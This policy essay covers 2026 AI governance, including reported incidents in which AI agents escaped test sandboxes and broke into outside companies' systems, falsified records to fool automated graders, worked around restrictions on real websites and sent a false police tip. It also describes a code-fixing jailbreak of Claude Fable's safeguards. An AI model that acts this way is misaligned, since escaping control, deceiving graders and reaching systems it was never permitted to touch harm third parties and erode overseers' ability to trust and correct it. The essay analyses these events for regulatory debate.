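Two OpenAI employees had warned executives months earlier that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing, according to emails seen by The New York Times (*OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security*, 2026). Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures in response.

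*消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the story, includes OpenAI's reply. A spokesman said the company takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns. He also accepted that its safety work needed to improve faster, and said the company had slowed some of its research.

The employees spoke anonymously, and the public cannot read the full emails. But OpenAI conceded in its own report that some early signals could have led to a faster response, which supports part of the criticism. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) is harsher, concluding from the same report that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on others.

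If the newspaper described the executives' reply accurately, the incident fits the earlier argument about competition. Better monitoring would have taken up OpenAI's time, while much of the harm from not having it fell on Hugging Face.

OpenAI's treatment of employees who complain is also disputed. In October, Huo (2026) reported in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* that three dismissed workers believed the company had punished them for speaking out about safety. OpenAI said it had fired them for mishandling sensitive information. The public evidence does not settle who is right. But if other employees believe the three workers, they may be slower to report problems, and outsiders would lose one of their few sources of information about tests inside a company.

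### Other incidents, serious and minor

Tests went wrong at Anthropic as well as at OpenAI. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cyber tests. Anthropic explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that it had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In one case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

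Anthropic had accidentally left network access open, so these models did not have to break out. A routine check of the network settings might have prevented the incidents. But Anthropic also judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real. It found no sign that they had tried to hide what they did.

Meta and Google confirmed similar failures. CNN reported Meta's in August in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026), and The Indian Express reported Google's in September in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). By then, models from four of the leading American developers had entered outside companies' systems without permission during tests.

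Other incidents were much less serious. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies (*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*). In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

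Whether one of these actions counts as "minor" can depend on who is judging. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam and did little damage. But the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

OpenAI keeps a public log of its own cases. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* calls the July break-in the most severe activity of its kind the company has found. 杨 lists other behaviour by OpenAI's systems, such as inventing data, uploading files to the public internet without permission and trying to break into US government websites.

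By late September, the companies were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, according to an Axios report cited in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026). This does not mean there were tens of thousands of break-ins, since many of the incidents might involve nothing worse than a model looking up an answer. OpenAI alone reviewed millions of records of its models' work. If, for illustration, 0.5% of five million records contained something suspicious, that would be 25,000 cases.

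The total also depends on how hard a company looks for incidents. A developer that reports none may have run its tests safely, or it may not have checked. A more useful count would give separate totals for models entering someone else's system, misusing a public website, and misbehaving only inside the sandbox.

### Did any law apply?

California decided that OpenAI did not have to report the break-in under SB 53, as Pho found. The harm was far too small to qualify, so only the clause on models that deceive their developers could have required a report. Agents had tried to falsify records, but OpenAI found that they were trying to fool automated graders and saw little evidence that they had tried to fool human reviewers.

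SB 53 requires frameworks to cover internal use. But to fine OpenAI for breaking its framework, the state would first have to show that the framework included a commitment to a stronger sandbox or a faster response.

The European position is less clear. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. This helps OpenAI with the research model, which it never planned to sell, but less with GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. Under the Code of Practice, companies are supposed to report a serious cybersecurity breach related to their model within five days, and a break-in carried out by the model plausibly counts. But the European Commission could not fine anyone until 2 August, 12 days after OpenAI told the public about the break-in.

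Computer-crime law fits these cases badly too. The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who intentionally gain access to a computer without permission. The case against a human hacker who had taken the same code and passwords would have been straightforward, but no one at OpenAI is known to have intended the attack, and a model cannot be prosecuted. A prosecutor could point to the alarms that staff had seen in June and July, but even serious carelessness does not amount to intent.

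A victim's remaining option is to sue for negligence, and the warnings would help show that OpenAI had been careless. But a company whose systems recover quickly may have few losses to claim, and it may also depend on the developer as a customer or partner. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for the details of the attack and $100 million worth of computing for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

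### Should the law regulate development?

MacCarthy and Beier argue that lawmakers should regulate how companies develop AI, because the summer's harm came before any outsider had access to the models. They accept that better sandboxes might have contained the agents, but point out that no sandbox is perfect and nobody knows how to guarantee that a model will behave as intended. They think the safest course would be to develop dangerous abilities no faster than the means of controlling them. But each company fears falling behind if it slows down alone, so MacCarthy and Beier want policymakers to oversee the creation of science-based rules for AI research.

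The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, takes a similar view. In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, Toh (2026) argues that safeguards must also cover "risky uses of advanced models behind closed doors", which would include internal deployment as well as tests. In July, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, made a more modest request for more visibility into how companies use their own AI internally, quoted in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026).

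American drug law offers a precedent for regulating tests. A company must apply to the FDA before it first tests a new drug on people, and the agency can put the trial on hold. Unlike the people in a drug trial, Hugging Face had not agreed to take part.

Strict rules that cover only release could make the problem worse. If a company needed a licence to sell a powerful model but not to use one, it would have more reason to keep its best models for internal work, such as writing code and running research. This would reduce the risk of misuse by customers but not the risk of a model escaping.

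Some security experts, such as Horatau (2026) in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, regard the break-in as an ordinary security failure. Engineers have assumed for decades that an attacker will eventually escape a sandbox, so they add further barriers and watch for escapes. OpenAI gave every agent access to one shared server connected to the network. On this view, the company mainly needed to follow established practice. That would make a rule easier to write, because an inspector could check for those barriers without predicting what a new model can do. Without a rule, however, companies may not follow established practice.

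Supporters of self-regulation can reply that disclosure and repair worked. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection and told the public a day later, although California did not require a report. It shut down the research model, let outsiders study the transcripts and published a long account of its mistakes. *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* (Maundrill, 2026) reported on the stronger safeguards in August. Anthropic also disclosed its failures and changed its tests.

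OpenAI staff made a central mistake on 27 June when they saw an alarm and let the test continue. Under the company's new rules, staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false. OpenAI also calculated that its new monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is encouraging, but the company was checking the system against an attack it already understood. An alarm also helps only if staff are willing to stop a test that executives want finished.

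Regulation could also discourage useful tests. A company that had to wait weeks for permission might test less often or less thoroughly. Governments can fail in these ways too, as UK AISI's exercise with Mythos 5 showed.

The case for relying on disclosure is weakest for the events before the break-in. On 5 July OpenAI knew that agents had taken administrator control of a server inside the company. It told the server's manufacturer about the flaw, but it had no clear duty to tell any authority that its models had found and exploited it. Two days later the tests were running again. A duty to report near misses would have let an official ask what had changed and whether the agents could still reach the internet through the same server.

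Such a duty would need a threshold, or regulators would receive tens of thousands of reports about trivial cheating. It could cover any case in which a model gains administrator access without permission or reaches a network that its developer meant to block. Serious cases could also lead to independent investigations, which METR has urged companies to allow, according to The Decoder. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* wanted the law to require such investigations if companies would not give investigators the access that the US transport safety board has after a plane crash.

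AI companies' September accord with President Trump did not create such a duty. Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that it lets the companies define the scope of their own oversight.

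## How did the US government come to review models before release?

The September accord was the latest in a series of arrangements that gave federal officials more influence over frontier models, although Congress never passed a law requiring developers to get approval. The series began with testing agreements under President Biden. Government pressure was strongest in June 2026, when the Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models and OpenAI let officials vet the first customers for one of its models.

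### Testing by agreement

In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, announced agreements to test models from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, CAISI has since renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026, a month after Anthropic announced Mythos, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

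The new agreements let CAISI test a model before and after its release. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) adds that developers may supply versions with reduced safeguards or none. OpenAI runs its own tests of dangerous abilities on a similar version that rarely refuses requests.

No law required the five companies to sign, and the agreements gave CAISI no veto over releases. If its testers found something alarming, they could tell the developer and the rest of the government, but the developer still decided whether to release the model.

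### The order of 2 June

The White House shelved a draft of President Trump's order on frontier models in May, then in June issued a text almost identical to one that Politico had published on 22 May, as Pompilio (2026) notes in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, identifies two notable changes. The signed order gave the government up to 30 days with a model before other trusted partners got it, down from up to 90 in the draft, though some people in the industry had wanted 14. It also added the Commerce Secretary to the officials whom the agencies in charge had to consult.

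The text, published in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives instructions to government agencies and makes an offer to developers. The process has five steps:

1. Agencies develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities and set a threshold.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials, whether a model passes the threshold and is therefore a "covered frontier model".
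3. A developer can ask whether a model it is still working on is covered.
4. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to protect critical infrastructure.

The agencies had to design this process within 60 days. Developers did not have to use it. Under the order, they "would be able to" take the last three steps.

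The 30-day review period comes before the release to trusted partners, not before general sale. If a developer used the full 30 days and then gave its partners a month of early access, the public would get the model about two months after the review began.

Whether a model is covered depends only on its cyber abilities. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not count. Developers also can't work out for themselves whether a model is covered, because the test is secret and they have to ask the government for the result. By contrast, a company can estimate whether it has used 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold in California and New York.

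The order's clause against compulsory licensing says only that nothing "in this section" authorises licensing, which leaves open whether another law does. The order's general provisions preserve agencies' existing legal powers. They also say that the order creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a company could not sue for a breach of the clause. The White House could therefore say accurately that the order created no licensing system, even if an agency demanded a licence under another law, as the Commerce Department did ten days later.

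### The shutdown of Claude Fable

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against cyber misuse, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing.

The agencies had barely started designing the voluntary process, so Anthropic had no official procedure to follow, but the government still tested Fable before launch. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* says US officials, UK AISI, private groups and the company's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak.

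At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. It barred the company from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence, even if the person lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company could still serve Americans, but it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

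The government did not publish the letter, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes. According to Anthropic, the letter gave no details of the danger. The company later learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards and that the government had seen their report. The researchers had essentially asked Fable to read some code and fix the flaws in it. Fable identified several vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

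Anthropic and the administration disagree about how serious this was. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's full cyber abilities. Anthropic, in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), says that many weaker models found the same flaws, and that every model it tried could reproduce the exploit, including its own much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

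If Anthropic is right, shutting off Fable did little to protect anyone from this technique, because an attacker could have used another model. By the company's account, CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after the incident and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong, which gives Anthropic some support. But outsiders can't properly compare Anthropic's account with the government's without seeing the government's evidence.

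The administration also objected to how Anthropic had responded. A senior official told Fox Business that the company's "recklessness" had led to the controls, and a person familiar with the calls said it had brushed off the government's concerns. A source close to Anthropic denied this, saying that officials gave no details in the first call and just asked the company to take Fable down within 90 minutes.

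Several sources also told Fox Business that the government had made clear to Anthropic that Fable would be the first test case for the June order. If so, officials expected Anthropic to cooperate under a voluntary process that did not yet exist, and used export controls when they thought the company had not cooperated.

### An unusual use of export law

According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter relied on a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also cited a rule that lets the department require a licence if an export might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

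Mayer Brown finds several parts of this approach new:

- The department had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology.
- It treated using a model over the internet as an export. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had taken the position that remote access to software generally is not one.
- It cited a rule about particular countries, but demanded a licence for every foreigner in the world.

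A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought the department lacked it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority. Mayer Brown, however, accepts that the concern about foreign military intelligence had some factual basis, given what the models could reportedly do.

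On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable was publicly available again the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The company admitted that the filter would also block harmless coding requests more often. That is a real drawback for programmers, and the filter's benefit is small if attackers could get the same help from weaker models.

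Anthropic also promised that day to give the government early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It said it would tell officials about significant jailbreaks and provide staff and computing power for government tests. These promises were voluntary in form, but Anthropic made them just after its two newest models had been offline for more than two weeks.

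The company remained cautious with Mythos 5 after the controls ended. It restored access for US organisations the government had approved, and said it was working with officials to expand access to other partners.

### How bad is a jailbreak?

Part of the trouble was that developers and governments had no agreed way to rate jailbreaks. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each one on four points:

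- how much it adds to what attackers can do with existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how easily someone can turn it into a real attack
- how easily someone can find or learn the technique.

A later draft turns the scores into a scale from CJS-0 to CJS-4, according to SecurityBrief UK. Anthropic was developing its proposal with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first point because weaker models could do the same. It might score high on the last because asking a model to fix some code takes no special knowledge. A shared scale would still have focused the argument in June on evidence both sides could examine, but it would not have settled what score would justify the government taking a model away from hundreds of millions of people.

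In its statement on 12 June, Anthropic supported letting officials block unsafe releases under a law with a fair and transparent process "grounded in technical facts". It objected that this action did not meet that standard.

### The staged release of GPT-5.6 Sol

On 26 June, while Fable was still offline, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group of customers after the government asked it to delay the general release. The Next Web (2026) reported that officials had individually approved about 20 partners, and called this the first time an American company had launched a frontier model under a government-managed access list.

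OpenAI described the staggered rollout of its most powerful model as voluntary. It shared customers' names with the government, which gave feedback (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI had received no legal order, but it was negotiating two weeks after the Commerce Department's letter and knew what the government could do.

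OpenAI's own framework did not require this delay. The company had concluded that Sol was below the Critical threshold for cybersecurity because, in tests on the Firefox and Chrome browsers, the model found the beginnings of an attack but did not produce a working one. Officials were therefore adding their own judgement to the developer's, as a licensing authority would.

CAISI evaluated Sol, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer the center's questions. The company began a general release on 9 July after the administration approved it, according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the process a "collaborative back and forth" in which officials raised concerns and the company resolved them. He said a company needs to be confident in its safety claims if it wants to offer a powerful model widely.

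Altman had reasons to be polite, because he was also discussing a possible government stake with the administration, whose goodwill OpenAI would need for later models. OpenAI was more critical when it announced the limited release. It wrote that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users and cyber defenders.

The 13-day delay may have done OpenAI little harm, because the company had said at the start that its staff would spend two more weeks trying to break Sol's safeguards before the general launch. A review could do much more harm to a company that had finished its tests and was about to lose customers to a competitor.

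The review was also narrow, because officials were deciding who could safely use Sol as a product. Two days after the general release, copies of Sol running without their usual filters took part in the break-in at Hugging Face. That problem arose in OpenAI's test environment, which was separate from the question before officials. A government could approve a release for good reasons and still miss a danger inside the company.

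### A framework the public can't read

The order's 60-day period ended on 1 August. Two days later, Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that officials had finished the voluntary framework. The White House went through it with selected companies on 4 August, and those present agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune (2026). The White House had no plans to publish the framework.

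The order classifies the tests and the threshold, but not the framework. There is good reason to hide the tests, because a developer could train a model to do well or badly on them. It is harder to see why the public shouldn't know who conducts a review, how long it takes or what happens if a company disagrees with the result. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

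Most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended the briefings or heard about them. Those who spoke to Axios for *Scoop* (2026) described these terms:

- A covered model is closed, has state-of-the-art abilities and poses a national security risk. The framework clearly defines neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk".
- During the review of up to 30 days, the model stays in a high-security environment, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who uses it.
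- Officials from several parts of the government take part, and no single office is in charge.
- Nothing in the framework restricts open models that developers have already released.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that were close to their final form. This would help with the problem UK AISI had when an early version of Mythos Preview did worse than a later one. The review would also come when the company is most eager to launch.

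If the limits on employees' access apply to the developer's own staff, they would restrict internal deployment for up to a month, which no American law does. But the developer could already have used earlier versions of the model for months.

The exemption for open models is one of the few terms to have received separate coverage, in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). It makes some practical sense, because most of the best open-weight models are Chinese and their developers would be unlikely to hand them to the NSA. An American review of open models would therefore mostly burden American companies.

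But the exemption covers the releases that nobody can undo. If the government finds a problem in a closed model a week after launch, the developer can fix it or shut the model off. Problems in an open-weight model have to be caught before publication. The exemption also lets a developer avoid the review by publishing its weights, though few companies would give away their best product for that reason.

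Smaller companies that weren't invited to the briefings complain that they can't be sure whether the framework covers them, although many with less advanced models will probably fall outside it. They also don't know how to become trusted partners, who get early access to other companies' models. Thierer and Lyons warned that licensing would favour large companies, and a secret voluntary system can do the same.

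### The September accord

On 29 September President Trump published the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", using his preferred term for AI in general. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the six signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Neither Amazon nor Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, is on the list.

Each company committed to put technical safety controls in place, have an internal team monitor them, hire an external auditor, and have an independent committee of its board review compliance. The accord set no dates or penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force.

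These commitments concern how a company runs itself and don't give the government a say in whether it releases a model. They could still help where earlier arrangements did little, because an internal team or an auditor could examine tests and internal deployment as well as finished products. OpenAI's executives reportedly dismissed two employees' warnings about monitoring before the Hugging Face break-in. They might have found it harder to dismiss an auditor who reported to the board.

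On 4 October Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Its leaders included the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). The task force's first action was to tell companies to report rogue behaviour by their models and fix it immediately. An Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during a test, according to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026).

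The task force's leaders warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", though no new law supported the warning. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting on 15 October. The task force gave itself 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to decide how the government should handle AI. One of its vice-chairs, Emil Michael, is to build a system for companies to warn the government early about hacks, jailbreaks and similar problems.

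Such a system could give officials the kind of near-miss reports they lacked in early July, when OpenAI knew that its agents had taken over an internal server. But the companies with the most embarrassing incidents have the most reason to stay quiet if the law doesn't require them to report.

On 3 December the companies and the task force agreed on the first deadlines, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

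| What each company has agreed to do | By the end of |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | December 2026 |
| Appoint an outside auditor | December 2026 |
| Publish a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards of its own for those controls | January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent board members to check that it is complying | January 2027 |

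The accord is easier to check than the promises companies made to Biden because it sets dates, so anyone can ask on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor. But a company could meet that deadline by signing a contract on 31 December, and the accord sets no date for the auditors to finish their work. The "key areas" that the internal controls must monitor are also not fully defined, according to a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026). The companies write their own minimum standards, much as they write their own safety frameworks under California's SB 53.

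Trump's statements during these months make it hard to predict what will follow. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", as the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). Two weeks later he signed the accord. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

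These remarks contradict each other less if Trump objects mainly to fixed rules rather than to government influence over companies. Export controls, requests and moral promises all leave the president free to change course. Developers have to plan releases months ahead, so they would probably find published rules easier to work with.

### Is this licensing?

The Economist wrote in July that the United States had started licensing AI releases. According to Roytburg and Nolan, former White House adviser Dean Ball argued that an "informal" licensing regime had existed since Mythos, with "no consistent rules". Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called it a "backdoor licensing regime". In its June order, however, the White House called the framework voluntary and ruled out reading it as a licensing requirement.

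Licensing means that the law forbids a release until an authority approves it, and neither of the June cases fully fits that definition. The letter to Anthropic had the force of law and required a licence, but it came three days after the release. OpenAI waited for approval before its general release, but it was not legally required to.

The critics' argument is stronger when the two cases are taken together. Once the Commerce Department had shown that it could get a model taken offline in an evening, a request from the government carried an implied threat. When refusing looks dangerous, nobody can tell whether a company agreed willingly. OpenAI may have done so, and Altman's account suggests that it found the discussions useful.

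Ball and The Economist are therefore close to right about June and early July. The White House is right about the law, since neither the order nor the accord requires approval for a release. Its use of "voluntary" is misleading mainly because it omits the export controls, which officials reportedly linked to the order.

It is harder to say whether the description still fits. The August framework at least gave companies a procedure and a time limit, and the September accord does not cover releases. But the framework is secret, so outsiders have little way of knowing whether officials have asked for further delays under it, or whether companies felt able to refuse.

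Anthropic's case also supports Londoño's view that informal licensing may be worse than formal licensing. The company had to fix a problem that the letter did not describe, to a standard nobody had set. There is no proof that officials favoured one company over another in June, but they treated Anthropic and OpenAI differently enough to invite suspicion.

### What a company could have refused

On paper, a developer could have said no to almost everything:

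| What the government wanted | Could a company lawfully refuse? | What might have followed |
|---|---|---|
| Tests by CAISI | Yes | Less cooperation with government testers |
| Early access under the June order | Yes | No penalty in the order |
| Fable offline within 90 minutes, requested by phone | Yes | Export controls, which Anthropic received |
| No foreign access to Fable or Mythos 5 without a licence | No, unless a court blocked the letter | Fines or prosecution |
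| Approved customers only for GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes | Possibly a similar letter |
| Review under the August framework | Apparently yes | Unknown, because the framework is secret |
| The September accord and its deadlines | Yes | Criticism, and perhaps binding rules later |
| Immediate reports of rogue behaviour | Probably, where no state law requires a report | An unspecified response from the task force |

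Only the export-control letter was compulsory. Anthropic could have gone to court, and Mayer Brown's analysis suggests that it would have had serious arguments. But negotiating was sensible even if it expected to win. Ignoring the letter while a case was pending would have risked criminal charges, and obeying it would have kept both models offline, probably for much longer than the 18 days the dispute lasted.

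A company's freedom to refuse also depends on who its customers are. A developer that sells only to American organisations it has already vetted could obey a letter banning foreign access and lose few customers. One with hundreds of millions of anonymous users around the world would have to shut down access completely, as Anthropic did.

If a court ruled that the Commerce Department had no power over remote access, companies could refuse later requests with much less fear. The lawsuit by Anthropic's customer raised that question, but the government's decision to lift the controls may have left the court with nothing to decide. If so, the next company to receive such a letter will be as unsure as Anthropic was whether the letter is lawful.

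## What could replace reliance on developers?

By mid-September 2026, members of Congress had introduced dozens of bills to regulate the AI industry or help it grow (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). The bills on frontier models differ most in who would decide whether a model is safe enough: a licensing authority, government testers, private auditors or a judge. Another approach leaves release to developers and focuses on protecting whatever a dangerous model might attack.

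To compare the proposals, suppose a developer has a model about as good as Claude Mythos Preview at breaking into software. The developer runs it on its own computers, has used it internally for six weeks and thinks its safeguards are good enough. It plans to start selling access to everyone on Monday.

### Licensing each release

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with two rival bills and describes it as a full licensing system. Developers of advanced models would need approval before each release. Private "independent verification organisations" would evaluate the models, under a new regulator in the Commerce Department.

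Under a licensing system, a developer could not sell a model until the regulator approved it, so the model would stay off the market if officials were busy or unsure. American drug law before 1962 instead let a company sell a drug unless the regulator objected in time. The difference matters most when the regulator knows too little to decide, because licensing then holds back safe products and a system of objections lets dangerous ones through.

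A licence for release would do nothing about the six weeks in which the company's own staff had already used the model.

Hashim and colleagues think MONITOR would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. That fairly describes how officials handled GPT-5.6 Sol in June, but it fits the August framework less well, since companies can apparently refuse a review under it.

Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a much larger authority, a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, in a bill that would also permanently ban artificial superintelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). The department might affect the model in the example, but the ban probably would not, since the model's danger comes from one ability.

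### Government testers with the power to block

Two Democrats and a Republican in the House of Representatives published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and a discussion draft about two weeks later. One of them, Sara Jacobs, said "no industry gets to police itself" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

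The bill that Hashim and colleagues consider the strongest of the three would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal as well as external deployment. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. In the example, the evaluators would have tested the model six weeks earlier, before the company's staff began using it.

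Even this might not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, because OpenAI was still testing the research model involved and a check before deployment could have come too late. But an evaluator working at OpenAI might have heard about the alarm on 27 June and asked why the test was still running. The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which would have given Hugging Face a much simpler claim than negligence.

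The draft would also let CAISI make companies set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and keep a specified amount of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. The rule on human oversight looks easier to enforce, because an inspector can check whether people approve each experiment. CAISI would have to measure a model's abilities accurately to enforce a limit on growth, but METR could not find an upper limit on Mythos 5's abilities.

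The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed it in January 2027, developers would mostly follow their own rules until July 2028.

Other bills would give the government access to models without creating such a large system. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 proposal by Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal. The proposal would require developers above a computing threshold to submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before putting them on the market. Republican Senator Ted Cruz blocked a bill that would have given the government 45 days' access.

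Senator Mark Warner's Secure A.I. Development Act would make developers give the NSA a model's weights at least 21 days before its release, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). With the weights, the NSA could remove the safeguards and test the model without the developer's help, though it would also have to protect its own copy from theft. Developers that didn't comply would be fined at least $100,000 for each day the model remained available. A company with $10 billion in yearly sales takes in about $27 million a day, so the minimum fine would be less than half a percent of its daily revenue.

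Warner's bill also uses capability rather than training computation to decide which models it covers. The text published by the Office of Sen. Warner (2026) covers any model that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health, or "could be modified" to do so. That would cover the model in the example even if its safeguards made it refuse every dangerous request. But the developer would have to recognise the danger to know that the law applied.

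### Auditors who check the company

A government could have outsiders check how a company makes its decisions, instead of approving models one at a time. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), by the former White House adviser Dean Ball and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan, argues for applying such rules to companies that spend very large sums on AI research, whatever models they build. Ball separately proposed that government-authorised private bodies should certify developers that volunteer. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of models.

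The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, takes a similar approach to deciding which companies to cover. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, any developer that trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations would have to publish transparency reports and report incidents. "Large" developers, those that had $50 million in revenue and had spent $1 billion on AI development over 36 months, would also have to register, publish a safety framework and undergo an independent audit every year.

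The FRONTIER Act's spending test would cover a well-funded company that sold little and kept its best models for its own research, even if the company's revenue stayed below California's much higher threshold. The test should also leave out most start-ups.

Trahan has since revised the bill. Hashim and colleagues describe the December version as the least prescriptive of the three. It relies on independent verification organisations and has no binding federal safety standards, though the government could still block a dangerous model. The developer in the example could probably release its model on Monday unless officials stepped in.

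An auditor who visited once a year might not have seen that model. But the auditor could have checked beforehand whether test results reached the people who made decisions, whether staff were allowed to stop a test, and who could overrule them. OpenAI's worst mistakes in June and July involved these procedures, and testing a finished model would not have revealed them.

The usual objection to outside audits is that auditors go easy on the companies that pay them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). Under this system, auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central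 pool and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories cut their pollution.

The experiment shows that the objection is sound, but also that a law can largely meet it by barring companies from choosing or paying their own auditors. The September accord, however, lets each signatory appoint its own auditor. AI audits may also be harder to check, because the Gujarat researchers could repeat a pollution reading, while someone checking an AI audit would often have no such measurement.

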